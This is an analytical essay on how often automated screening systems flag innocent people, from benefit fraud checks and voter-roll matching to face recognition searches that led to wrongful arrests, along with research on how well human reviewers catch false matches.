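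For the same reason, the Court ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human involvement. If nobody can tell why a program flagged someone, a reviewer cannot judge whether the flag was justified. In *Court ruling on passenger data*, Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, described this as a ban on "black box" algorithms for scoring passengers' risk. The Court's wording is a little narrower and may not cover a model that stops learning before anyone uses it.

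The Court also barred countries from collecting data on flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). In March 2025 the EU's data protection authorities were still advising governments on how to bring their laws into line, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *EDPB statement on PNR Directive implementation* (2025). The Commission defends the scheme on the grounds that national authorities reported results against terrorism and crime that they could not have got any other way. That may be true of some cases, but this defence doesn't show how many innocent passengers the units need to examine for each one.

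### Voter rolls

SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) is a federal database that American agencies use to check people's immigration status and citizenship. In 2025 the Trump administration expanded it and urged states to check their voter rolls against it. Texas checked more than 18 million voters and flagged 2,724 (about 0.015%) as "potential noncitizens", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025). One of them, a man named Nel, was born in South Africa and had been a U.S. citizen for more than a decade. His county gave him 30 days to send proof of citizenship, or it would cancel his registration.

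No one has published a full count of how many of the 2,724 were citizens. The Texas Tribune found at least 87 voters in 29 counties whom the database had wrongly flagged, or 3% of the list, and election officials suspected there were more. In Duval County, all three people flagged were citizens. In Boone County, Missouri, more than half were. In Charlotte County, Florida, the tool flagged 15 of 176,000 names as noncitizens, and PolitiFact reports that two of those people had already sent in proof that they were naturalised citizens. Recently naturalised people seem to be at particular risk, presumably because some of the records SAVE consults date from before they became citizens.

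A tiny error rate can produce results like these. If the database wrongly flagged one citizen in 20,000, Texas would have about 900 false flags, a third of its list.

Texas could have removed some of the errors before sending any letters. Its public safety department, which issues driving licences, holds proof of citizenship for many residents, but the Secretary of State's office told the Texas Tribune that it had not initially compared the list with those records. The office asked counties to investigate the people flagged and did not cancel their registrations itself. The notices said that a county would reinstate anyone who later produced proof of citizenship. Reinstatement limits the harm to voters who discover the mistake in time, but does little for those who learn of it at a polling station.

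Earlier attempts to find noncitizens by matching databases had similar problems. According to Protect Democracy's *The SAVE tool, explained*, Alabama made 3,251 voters inactive before the 2024 election and later acknowledged that at least 2,074 of them (64%) were eligible. Texas cancelled 6,500 registrations, although its officials had identified only 581 of those voters as noncitizens.

### Benefit claims and unanswered letters

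From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find fraud. It compared claimants' reports with employers' records and treated a discrepancy as a sign of fraud. The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If no answer arrived within 10 days, it could find the claimant guilty of fraud without staff reviewing the case. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect it.

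The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that the system had made by itself and concluded that 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part, it concluded that 44% were wrong. These figures concern only fraud, so some of the people cleared may still have been overpaid by mistake. In its defence, the agency said it had ended automatic findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. The state later agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

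MiDAS treated silence as proof, and Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), did something similar but milder in 2025, when it looked for parents who had moved abroad and were still receiving child benefit. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a 2024 pilot in which HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office matched them against airline data and returned those who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 of these for reasons such as the claimant's death, which left 4,183. Payroll records cleared 527, and HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656. It found that 2,245 of the 4,183 (54%) were no longer eligible.

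In August 2025 HMRC began a much larger exercise. Experienced staff were unavailable, and their temporary replacements could not easily interpret payroll records, so HMRC stopped checking payroll at the start of the process. The travel data now covered five years instead of one, which HMRC did not notice until later. By October it had stopped payments to 23,794 families and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. For trips to most European countries, HMRC sent a 14-page form with 73 questions.

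Many of the flags came from incomplete data. The airline records included cancelled bookings and missed return trips by ferry or train. Some families in Northern Ireland had flown home to Dublin and driven across the border, where nobody records arrivals. Of the 826 claimants in Northern Ireland whom HMRC investigated, 744 (90%) were eligible, according to a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026).

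Jonathan Athow, an HMRC director, told MPs that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, too few to reveal the problem (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). But if close to 90% of those 140 people had been eligible, compared with fewer than half of flagged claimants overall, a breakdown by region would have revealed it. The payroll check may have hidden the problem by clearing many of these claimants before an enquiry began.

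The share of flags that HMRC counted as correct changed sharply over time:

| End of month | Confirmed eligible | Found ineligible | Share of closed cases found ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% |

Families who still lived in the UK had good reason to reply quickly, so HMRC cleared them first. In January and February it closed about 9,500 more cases and found roughly nine in ten of them ineligible. Dunton reports that the people whose cases were still open in January had not responded to HMRC's letters or calls, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. HMRC now counts 9,300 people as ineligible, probably most of them because they did not reply.

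Failing to reply to HMRC's letter is some evidence that a family has emigrated, because a family abroad is less likely to receive a letter sent to its old address. But a family that has moved across town may not receive it either, and a parent may give up on a form with 73 questions. The number found ineligible fell by about 300 between February and July as people asked HMRC to reconsider. That could mean nearly all the other decisions were right, or that few people knew how to challenge them. HMRC may also have cleared some people who were ineligible. It began letting people confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, and the National Audit Office thinks this probably made the check easier to pass.

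Early figures also overstated how many flagged families were innocent. In January HMRC told MPs that it had restored payments to 17,048 families, 71% of those affected, and newspapers reported that this many families had had their payments wrongly stopped. HMRC then found recording errors in its data and corrected the number of eligible families to about 14,400, or 61%. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises the letter in which HMRC told Parliament that it had underestimated how effective the exercise was.

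HMRC argues that the exercise protected about £60 million of public money, that the travel data were meant only to start an enquiry, and that staff decided whether to suspend each payment. It also argues that checking flagged people is less of a burden than regularly asking all 6.9 million families to prove their eligibility. These are good reasons to send letters, but they do not justify stopping payments first. Child benefit for one child is about £117 a month, so giving every family a month to reply would have risked roughly that much for each ineligible claimant with one child, and HMRC could have tried to recover it. Since March 2026, HMRC has given families a month to reply before it suspends payments. It has also restored the payroll check and added ferry and train data. Almost half of the first 650 or so cases it closed under the new rules were ineligible.

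Flags on housing benefit claims also became less accurate after the pilot. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions scores claims by their risk of being wrong, and local councils must review those with high scores. In the pilot, 64% of flagged claims were for the wrong amount. Over the next three years the figure was between 34% and 37%, and councils reviewed more than 200,000 claims that turned out to be right, the Guardian reported in 2024 from data obtained by Big Brother Watch. HMRC had also predicted that about 64% of the people it investigated would be ineligible, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. Agencies should expect a lower figure in full use than in the pilot, particularly if they change the data or the staff.

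### School accounts

Gaggle, an American company, scans pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. Its software flags messages and documents, and Gaggle's reviewers look at them before alerting the school. Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over 10 months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms about homework, the Associated Press reported in 2025.

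These judgements are less certain than a check of someone's identity or address. A pupil in real distress may convince a teacher that nothing is wrong, and a teacher may take a dark joke seriously and record it as a genuine concern. The harm from a false alarm also depends on whom the school calls. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl for joking in an online chat about killing people, and she spent a night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended, which is to let adults step in before the police need to be involved.

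### Why the results differ so much

| System | Flagged | Flags that proved right | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition, London, 2024–25 | at least 972 people | about 99% or more | officers on the spot |
| EU air passengers, 2019 | 5,900 per million | about 19% | staff of the police units |
| SAVE voter check, Texas, 2025 | 2,724 people | unknown | county officials |
| MiDAS, automatic findings, 2013–15 | 40,195 findings | 15% | the agency, years later |
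| UK housing benefit, after the pilot | over 300,000 claims | 34–37% | local councils |
| UK child benefit, pilot | 4,183 people | 54% | HMRC staff |
| UK child benefit, 2025 | 23,794 people | 39% | HMRC staff, partly from silence |
| Gaggle, Lawrence, Kansas | over 1,200 incidents | just over a third | school officials |

London's cameras produce few false alerts partly because the watchlist is short and the threshold is high. If the list holds 10,000 faces, one false alert per 300,000 passers-by means one false match per 3 billion comparisons. If the police replaced the list with all 19 million custody photographs and kept the same threshold, scanning three million people would produce about 19,000 false alerts instead of 10. This assumes that false alerts rise in proportion to the size of the list.

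Benefit flags also do fairly well, but this is because mistakes in benefit payments are common. In HMRC's pilot, at least 1.1% of a random sample of claimants had become ineligible, and the system flagged about 1% of those who were still eligible. If it caught every ineligible claimant, a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 100 and raised the chance that a claimant was ineligible from 1.1% to 54%. If ineligible claimants had been as rare as the guilty people in the million-person scan, about 1% of the flags would have been correct.

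An agency's flags will be right more often if it looks for something more common, such as incorrect payments rather than fraud, but each correct flag then justifies less. HMRC attributes most incorrect child benefit payments to claimants who did not report a change in their circumstances. Some will have hidden it on purpose and others will have forgotten, so the 39% measures incorrect payments and is only an upper limit on fraud. In SNAP, the American food-aid programme, the government itself can cause the error. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, explains that in 2024 any payment more than $56 above or below the correct amount counted as an error, even if a caseworker had typed in the wrong wage. MiDAS did most of its damage by treating such discrepancies as fraud.

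### People the systems did not flag

Every percentage in the table describes only the people whom a system flagged. In its pilot, HMRC did not investigate the roughly 195,700 claimants whom the travel data had not flagged. If 1% of them had also moved abroad, the system missed nearly 2,000 people and found only about half of those it was looking for. The police also do not know how many wanted people walked past their cameras unrecognised. An agency that counts only its successes cannot tell whether its system finds guilty people in general or only those who are easiest to find.

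An agency can measure how often its flags are wrong by using audits like SNAP's. Each month, state officials draw a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine each file, interview the household again and collect new information. An agency that ran its flagging system on these households could count both the system's false flags and the errors it missed. Chohlas-Wood used the sample to simulate a system in which AI checks case files for mistakes and human reviewers then look at what it flags. The simulation starts from an assumed precision of 80% because the system does not exist yet. An agency considering such a system should test it on the audited households before relying on that number.

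## How does a false face match become an arrest?

The percentages above show how often flags were wrong, but not why officials act on the wrong ones. Lawsuits and press conferences describe how four people, all apparently innocent, were jailed after face recognition searches. Much of the detail comes from their lawyers, so some of it is still allegation.

### Robert Dillon

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. A police officer used his phone to photograph the security footage as it played on a computer screen. The restaurant's manager told the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the man was a regular customer. O'Connell sent pictures to nearby police forces, and James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran them through face recognition. The statewide gallery held more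 than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving licence photographs.

O'Connell's notes record the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The notes appear in the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, filed in Dillon's lawsuit. They are firmer evidence than the claims its lawyers make "upon information and belief", meaning that they think the claims are true but cannot yet prove them. These include the claims that the face in the pictures was shadowed and turned from the camera, and that Walters did not warn of the result's limits or say how many other candidates the search had returned.

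O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon says he denied ever having been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. By his account, O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was Dillon. In January 2024 the manager picked Dillon's photograph out of six and wrote that she was 100% sure. Two days later, an analyst found that no licence plate reader in the county had recorded either of Dillon's vehicles around the date of the crime. The file then went untouched for six months. On 31 July O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant, and a judge signed it the next day.

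The application quoted the 93% figure and presented the manager's choice as agreeing with it. Dillon's lawyers allege that it left out the phone call, the plate search, the distance and the manager's remark about a regular customer. The plate search was weak evidence, since plate readers miss cars and a culprit can travel in someone else's. The manager's remark was much stronger evidence, because if Dillon was the man the manager recognised, he was a regular at a restaurant five hours from his home.

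Where a candidate lives can distinguish a culprit from a lookalike far better than his face can. Suppose that 90% of the false candidates from a statewide gallery live outside the Jacksonville area, but only 2% of the restaurant's regulars do. Learning that a candidate lives far away would divide the odds that he is the right man by 45. That would reduce the 40% chance from the earlier example of 100 searches to about 1.5%. The inputs are guesses, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would leave Dillon a likely suspect.

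A sheriff's deputy arrested him at home on 26 August 2024. He spent the night in custody and pledged the title to his truck to get out on bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest. (His lawyers count 69, but the dates they give make it 59.)

The Jacksonville Beach police said that they submit all warrant requests to prosecutors and that "it is solely their decision" whether to proceed. Jacksonville Sheriff T.K. Waters, whose sergeant had supplied the 93% figure, said he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering him a face recognition hit as probable cause. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the state system, said that its results are "never 'matches'" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to rely on one. Dillon sued in June 2026. His amended complaint, filed in July, names the city, O'Connell, Walters and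 Waters as defendants.

His lawyers allege that the sheriff's office has since repeated the mistake. In March 2026, police arrested Jalil Richardson over a car theft after a face search, whose result the office's staff called an "85% match", and a photo line-up. He had been at work in North Carolina, 400 miles away. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, and he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

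### Angela Lipps

The Tennessee grandmother mentioned earlier is Angela Lipps. In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card's photograph through Clearview AI, a face search engine, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media. They passed her name to Fargo's detectives, who wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the banks' surveillance pictures. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted this in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), and pointed out that the photograph on a fake card might not show the person using it.

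This mistake differs from the one in Dillon's case. If the thief had put a stranger's photograph on the card, even a flawless search would have found the stranger. It is still unclear whether the card showed Lipps or someone who looked like her.

A Fargo detective reportedly wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. Nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest. Lipps alleges that the woman in the videos had a different build, features and tattoos. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), she also alleges that the detective, Lucas Heck, did not disclose that the search had used the card or that such results are only leads. West Fargo's detectives had the same search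 result and decided they lacked enough evidence to charge anyone.

Lipps spent 163 days in jail, from 14 July to 24 December 2025, according to a police timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026). News reports usually say six months. She spent the first 108 days in Tennessee, and the false match may not account for all of them. Her own complaint attributes the delay to alleged probation violations in an unrelated Tennessee case, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). In North Dakota she could not pay a $100,000 bond.

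Fargo police say they did not learn that she was in the local jail until 5 December. On 12 December her lawyer told them about evidence that cleared her, including bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Prosecutors dropped the charges 11 days later. By then she had spent more than five months in custody and had lost her home, her car and her dog.

Zibolski at first defended the investigation. A week later, on 24 March 2026, he acknowledged errors and apologised for the damage to public trust. He did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. The prosecutors had dismissed the charges without prejudice, which allows them to charge her again. On 25 March the department issued a policy telling officers to submit all the images from an incident and barring them from using other police forces' face recognition. Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10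 million in September. Fargo's lawyers deny all her allegations and have asked the court to dismiss the case permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

### Kimberlee Williams

In December 2019 and January 2020, a woman impersonated account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a security camera picture to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition and replied with the name and photograph of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma.

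Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the ACLU, which represents her, describe how that reply reached the police. The bank investigator told police in Montgomery County that "facial recognition software" had identified her, without saying who ran the search or how. The investigator told police in the other two counties only that someone had "recognized" her and that she was a suspect in the Montgomery County case, so the result of one anonymous search looked to them like a suspect already known to another force.

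Detectives compared the two faces and thought they looked similar. They did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland, although her social media posts had location tags from Oklahoma. They also did not look into a name on a fraudulent cheque that did not match any of the account holders. The ACLU alleges that the detectives concealed the face search from the court in their warrant applications.

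On 23 June 2021, Williams went with her daughter to deliver food to a military base in Oklahoma, and a routine identity check at the gate revealed the warrants. She spent six months in jail, first in Oklahoma and then in two Maryland counties. When prosecutors dropped the last charges in December, the jail released her with no phone and no money, halfway across the country from her home. In April 2026, the ACLU wrote to the three police forces asking for accountability and changes in policy.

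### Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026 police in Southampton handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home. They held him for almost 10 hours over a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Thames Valley Police had searched the national database of custody photographs with a picture from a security camera, and the software had matched it to him. His photograph was there only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out.

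Choudhury says the burglar looked about 18 and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. He told the police he could prove he had been in meetings for his job in Southampton when the burglary happened, but they took him into custody. By his account, the officers who eventually interviewed him said they could see from the pictures that he was not the man.

Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police deny acting unlawfully. The force says the arrest was based on "the investigating officers' own visual assessment", made after the software's match, and that racial profiling played no part. But the article also reports that an officer replying to the man's complaint accepted that bias in the technology may have contributed to the arrest, and saw no need to raise the case so that others could learn from it.

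Officers did look at the pictures before the arrest, but they were comparing the burglar with a face that the software had chosen because it resembled him. The age of the custody photograph may also have misled them. Gould writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that it was more than four years old. It would have shown Choudhury at about 21, much closer in age to the man on the camera than he was when police came to his door. A current photograph or a video call might have cleared him in minutes.

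Choudhury is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police and from the Hampshire force, which made the arrest. The arrest put a newer photograph of him on the database, and he fears this will lead to more false matches.

### From a lookalike to a suspect

In the three American cases, the police force that sought the arrest had not run the search, and information disappeared each time one organisation passed the result to another. O'Connell received a single name and a percentage instead of the candidate list, and two of the Maryland forces received just a name. An officer who receives only this cannot tell how poor the original picture was or how many other people scored almost as high.

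Judges were told different things in different cases. The Maryland police allegedly left the search out of their applications. The Florida application disclosed it, but the 93% similarity score probably made the case look stronger than omitting the search would have, because a reader could easily mistake the score for the probability that Dillon was the man police were looking for.

Someone then confirmed the match by eye, in Dillon's case a witness choosing from a photo line-up. Police normally fill a line-up with people who resemble the suspect. After a false match, the suspect is in the line-up because he looks like the culprit, while the others were chosen because they look like him, so he is likely to look most like the person the witness remembers. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed a line-up of this kind. Detroit and Indiana no longer allow police to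 seek an arrest based only on a face match and a line-up.

The confirmation made the other evidence seem less important. Each of the four lived at least 100 miles from the crime, and detectives could have sought phone, bank or work records before the arrest. Two of them told police they had been somewhere else, and Dillon did so eight months before his arrest. Zibolski attributed his department's errors to a lack of knowledge or an oversight and found no sign of malice.

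These are ordinary failures of detective work, and police arrested the wrong people long before computers could compare faces, but careless work does more harm when the suspect comes from a face search. If a detective skips the alibi check on a local man with a known link to the victim, the suspect still has some real chance of being guilty. In these four cases, nothing connected the person with the crime before the search, so once the match turned out to be worthless, there was no case left.

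### Fifteen known arrests

Dillon is one of 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after a false face match, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The arrests took place between February 2019 and March 2026. The count excludes Choudhury and a black man who received damages from South Wales Police in early 2026 after they held him for 13 hours.

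Fifteen arrests in seven years is very few compared with the number of searches. British police alone run about 25,000 a month on the national database. But dividing arrests by searches would not give an error rate, even if both figures came from the same country.

The count of arrests is a minimum. A case is counted only if the person finds out that police used face recognition, can show that the match was wrong, and tells a lawyer or a journalist. Dillon's complaint gives the dates of both the arrest and the first public report for 13 cases. The median gap is eight months, but Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become public and Williams's nearly five, so more arrests from recent years will probably come to light. Some people may also have pleaded guilty to minor charges to get out of jail, and nobody would count them.

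Like the number of faces scanned in London, the number of searches is the wrong denominator, because most searches don't lead to an arrest. Suppose one British search in 50 led to an arrest, and 1% of the people arrested were the wrong person. Police would then wrongly arrest 60 people a year, or only one for every 5,000 searches. If 10% were the wrong person, police would wrongly arrest 600 people a year, still only 0.2% of searches.

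The Metropolitan Police credit live cameras with the 962 arrests described earlier, and Thames Valley Police report six arrests from scanning about 100,000 faces. These totals don't show how many arrests led to convictions, or how many of the people police would have found anyway. They also come from live cameras, where an officer can check a person's identity on the spot. That check doesn't help when detectives search for an unknown face in a still picture. Lipps and Dillon could prove who they were, but that did not clear them.

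A police force could work out the missing rate by recording every arrest that began with a face search and how each case ended. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), the policy that followed Lipps's case, calls for a monthly review of searches and their outcomes. The figures would be most useful if the department published them and counted dropped charges separately from findings that police had arrested the wrong person.

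## Can human reviewers catch false flags?

The police who wanted Alvi Choudhury arrested had compared the pictures themselves and still chose the wrong man. Agencies often respond to worries about false flags by promising that a person will check each one. How well this protects innocent people depends on how many false flags the reviewer rejects, and most research on that question concerns faces.

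### What one reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer checks the 10,089 people flagged in the million-person scan, keeping 90% of the true flags and rejecting 90% of the false ones. She clears about 9,000 innocent people and nine guilty ones, which leaves 81 guilty people and 1,000 innocent ones on the list. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 7.5%, but about 12 in 13 of the people still flagged are innocent.

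If an agency measured the 90% on randomly chosen innocent people, the figure will be too high for flagged ones, because the system picked them out for looking suspicious. In a face search, the resemblance that gave an innocent man his high score can also mislead the reviewer. If she rejects only half of the false flags, precision rises to just 1.6%.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested whether people catch false matches from four commercial face recognition algorithms. They ran each algorithm on good portraits of about 2,100 people and picked out pairs of different people that it scored as very similar. Each of 801 untrained volunteers then judged 12 pairs, nine showing different people and three showing the same person. The volunteers did not know the algorithm's result.

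The reviewers confirmed 67% of the true matches. They accepted 8.5% of an algorithm's false matches when its threshold was loose (wrongly matching between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers) and 21% when it was strict (between one in 100,000 and one in a million). The table applies these rates to the million-person scan, purely as an illustration, and to the earlier example of 100 face searches in which 40 of the top candidates were correct.

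| Reviewer | True flags kept | False flags kept | Precision, million-person scan | Precision, 100 face searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100% | 100% | 0.9% | 40% |
| Assumed above | 90% | 10% | 7.5% | 86% |
| Edakoth and colleagues, loose threshold | 67% | 8.5% | 6.6% | 84% |
| Edakoth and colleagues, strict threshold | 67% | 21% | 2.8% | 68% |

A strict threshold is still worth having, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the false matches that remain. An agency that tightens the false match rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 gets a hundredth as many false matches. Reviewers accept about 2.5 times as large a share of them, so about a fortieth as many get past both the software and the reviewer. The choice of algorithm also matters. At the strict setting, the volunteers accepted nearly twice as many of one algorithm's false matches as another's, although the algorithms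 were about equally accurate.

These rates could be too high or too low for real work. The researchers used the most similar pairs in each range, and they expect trained examiners to do better. But all the photographs were of good quality, and a national gallery would contain closer lookalikes than a set of 2,100 people. The volunteers also saw three times as many pairs showing different people as pairs showing the same person, which may have made them more likely to answer "different".

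Figures from real agencies are harder to interpret. The EU's passenger-data staff discarded some flags, but nobody has reported how many of those were correct. In Michigan, fraud findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as the automatic ones, but the staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

Passport offices use face search to catch people who apply under a second name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) describes a test built from real Australian passport applications. An older version of Cognitec's software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight closest faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say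 that the applicant was not in the list.

The 24 passport officers who reviewed such lists in their daily work were right 48% of the time, as were 48 untrained people. Answering "absent" every time would have scored 50%. Seven specialist examiners, who do detailed comparisons when the office suspects fraud, scored 69%. Years in the job made no difference. The passport staff's individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so an agency could gain a lot by testing its reviewers and choosing the best.

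The test was hard partly because many of the photographs were old. For adult applicants, the two pictures were almost ten years apart on average. Face recognition has improved greatly since 2015, but better software does not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment comparing older and newer algorithms. The newer ones returned more convincing lookalikes, so examiners picked the right person less often when he was on the list and wrongly picked someone more often when he was not. An agency may still gain overall, because a better algorithm also puts the right person on the list more often.

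Longer lists cause similar problems. In another experiment that Argueta and colleagues cite, professional examiners searched lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. They made more false identifications and missed more true ones on the longer lists. In the case of Robert Williams, whom police in Michigan wrongly arrested, the examiner chose the ninth face on a list of 243.

Argueta and colleagues also tested the next step, in which a witness sees the chosen face in a line-up. They had 104 students learn a man's face by sorting photographs of him from photographs of others. After a short break, the students looked at six faces one at a time. In some line-ups, the researchers replaced the man with his closest lookalike from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 police booking photographs. The students chose the lookalike 8% of the time when he came from the smallest gallery, 9% for the middle one and 20%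 for the largest. When the man was in the line-up, 55% chose him.

A witness's choice therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 6.7 if the suspect came from the gallery of 500 (55% divided by 8.2%) and about 2.7 if he came from the gallery of 24,000. The search that led police to Robert Dillon covered a gallery more than 1,000 times larger. Witnesses would choose a perfect double as often as the culprit, so their choice would not be evidence of guilt. The 20% figure is at best a rough guide because it rests on lookalikes of only six men, all of them black. The students were also recalling a face they had studied for minutes, which few witnesses have done.

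### A score or a verdict on the screen

The volunteers who judged pairs for Edakoth and colleagues never saw the software's answer, but real reviewers usually do. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output over other available information *automation bias*. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) showed this bias in experiments using pairs of faces with on-screen labels. When the label marked a pair as unresolved, people recognised between 40% and 69% of the pairs that showed different people. They generally did worse when the label gave a wrong verdict.

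In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged whether 78 pairs of faces matched, first alone and then after seeing a simulated system's answer. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have scored 92.3% by copying every answer. On the six pairs the system got wrong, participants did worse after seeing its answer than before.

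The participants could not tell good advice from bad. When their first answer was a guess, they switched to the system's answer 30% of the time if it was right and 33% if it was wrong. They changed their answers more often when they saw the faces for two seconds than for ten. The experiment could not establish whether having less time also makes people accept more errors, because the system made only two errors at each speed.

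A similarity score can change how alike two faces look to a reviewer without changing whom the reviewer picks. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 American adults a picture of a robber and three candidates, all presumably innocent, who were randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the candidate with the 98 as most similar to the robber (4.2 on average, against 3.6 and 3.2). But they chose the three candidates about equally often, and a quarter of participants chose nobody.

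In the experiment's other task, the researchers attached a random fact to each candidate. One had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime happened, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% picked the man with the convictions, 23% picked the man who had served in the Coast Guard, and 26% picked the man who could not have done it because he was in prison.

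A criminal record can be a legitimate reason to suspect someone, but it is not evidence about whose face is in a picture. If knowing about the record makes the face look more similar to a detective, and he then cites both the resemblance and the record, he has counted the record twice.

The participants' inattention may explain why so many chose the man in prison, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had read. The candidates in the two tasks also differed in race, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a story sways people more than a number does. The participants were not trained examiners, but many real users aren't trained either. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 government audit which found that 5% of the FBI agents who used face search had completed formal training in it.

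### When true cases are rare

A reviewer can also dismiss true flags. If the reviewer of the million-person scan spends five minutes on each file, the work takes her 841 hours, or about 21 working weeks, and she reaches a guilty person's file about once every nine hours. People are bad at spotting things that rarely appear, a pattern psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*.

The evidence on faces comes from identity document checks, where impostors are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people missed about a quarter of mismatched pairs when these made up half of the test, and nearly half when they made up a tenth. Professionals also miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. Just as people at a passport desk get used to answering "same person", someone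 reviewing flags from a mass screen would presumably get used to answering "false alarm". If that reviewer missed half of the true flags, only 45 of the 90 guilty people would stay on the list.

The low-prevalence effect also makes the results in White and colleagues look optimistic. Half of their lists contained the applicant, whereas they cite an estimate that about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent.

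Reviewers may also stop trusting a system that keeps raising the same alarm. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people in the UK to diagnose imaginary patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, and told them that dengue was very rare in Europe. Each participant judged 120 patients, answering once before and once after seeing an AI system's advice. Half of the advice came from a system trained on equal numbers of each disease, and half from a system whose training data were about 90% dengue. The researchers chose the cases so that each system was right exactly half the time.

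The skewed system's advice doubled the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced system's advice. As the trials went on, participants also became more likely to choose dengue before they saw the skewed system's advice. Yet when their first answer was wrong and the skewed system's was right, they switched to its answer 12% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the balanced system.

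The experiment has limits as a model of screening. Its simulated data contained equal numbers of the three diseases, so participants who relied on dengue being rare would not necessarily have been the most accurate. A real system that was wrong half the time would also be far more precise than most of the mass screens described earlier.

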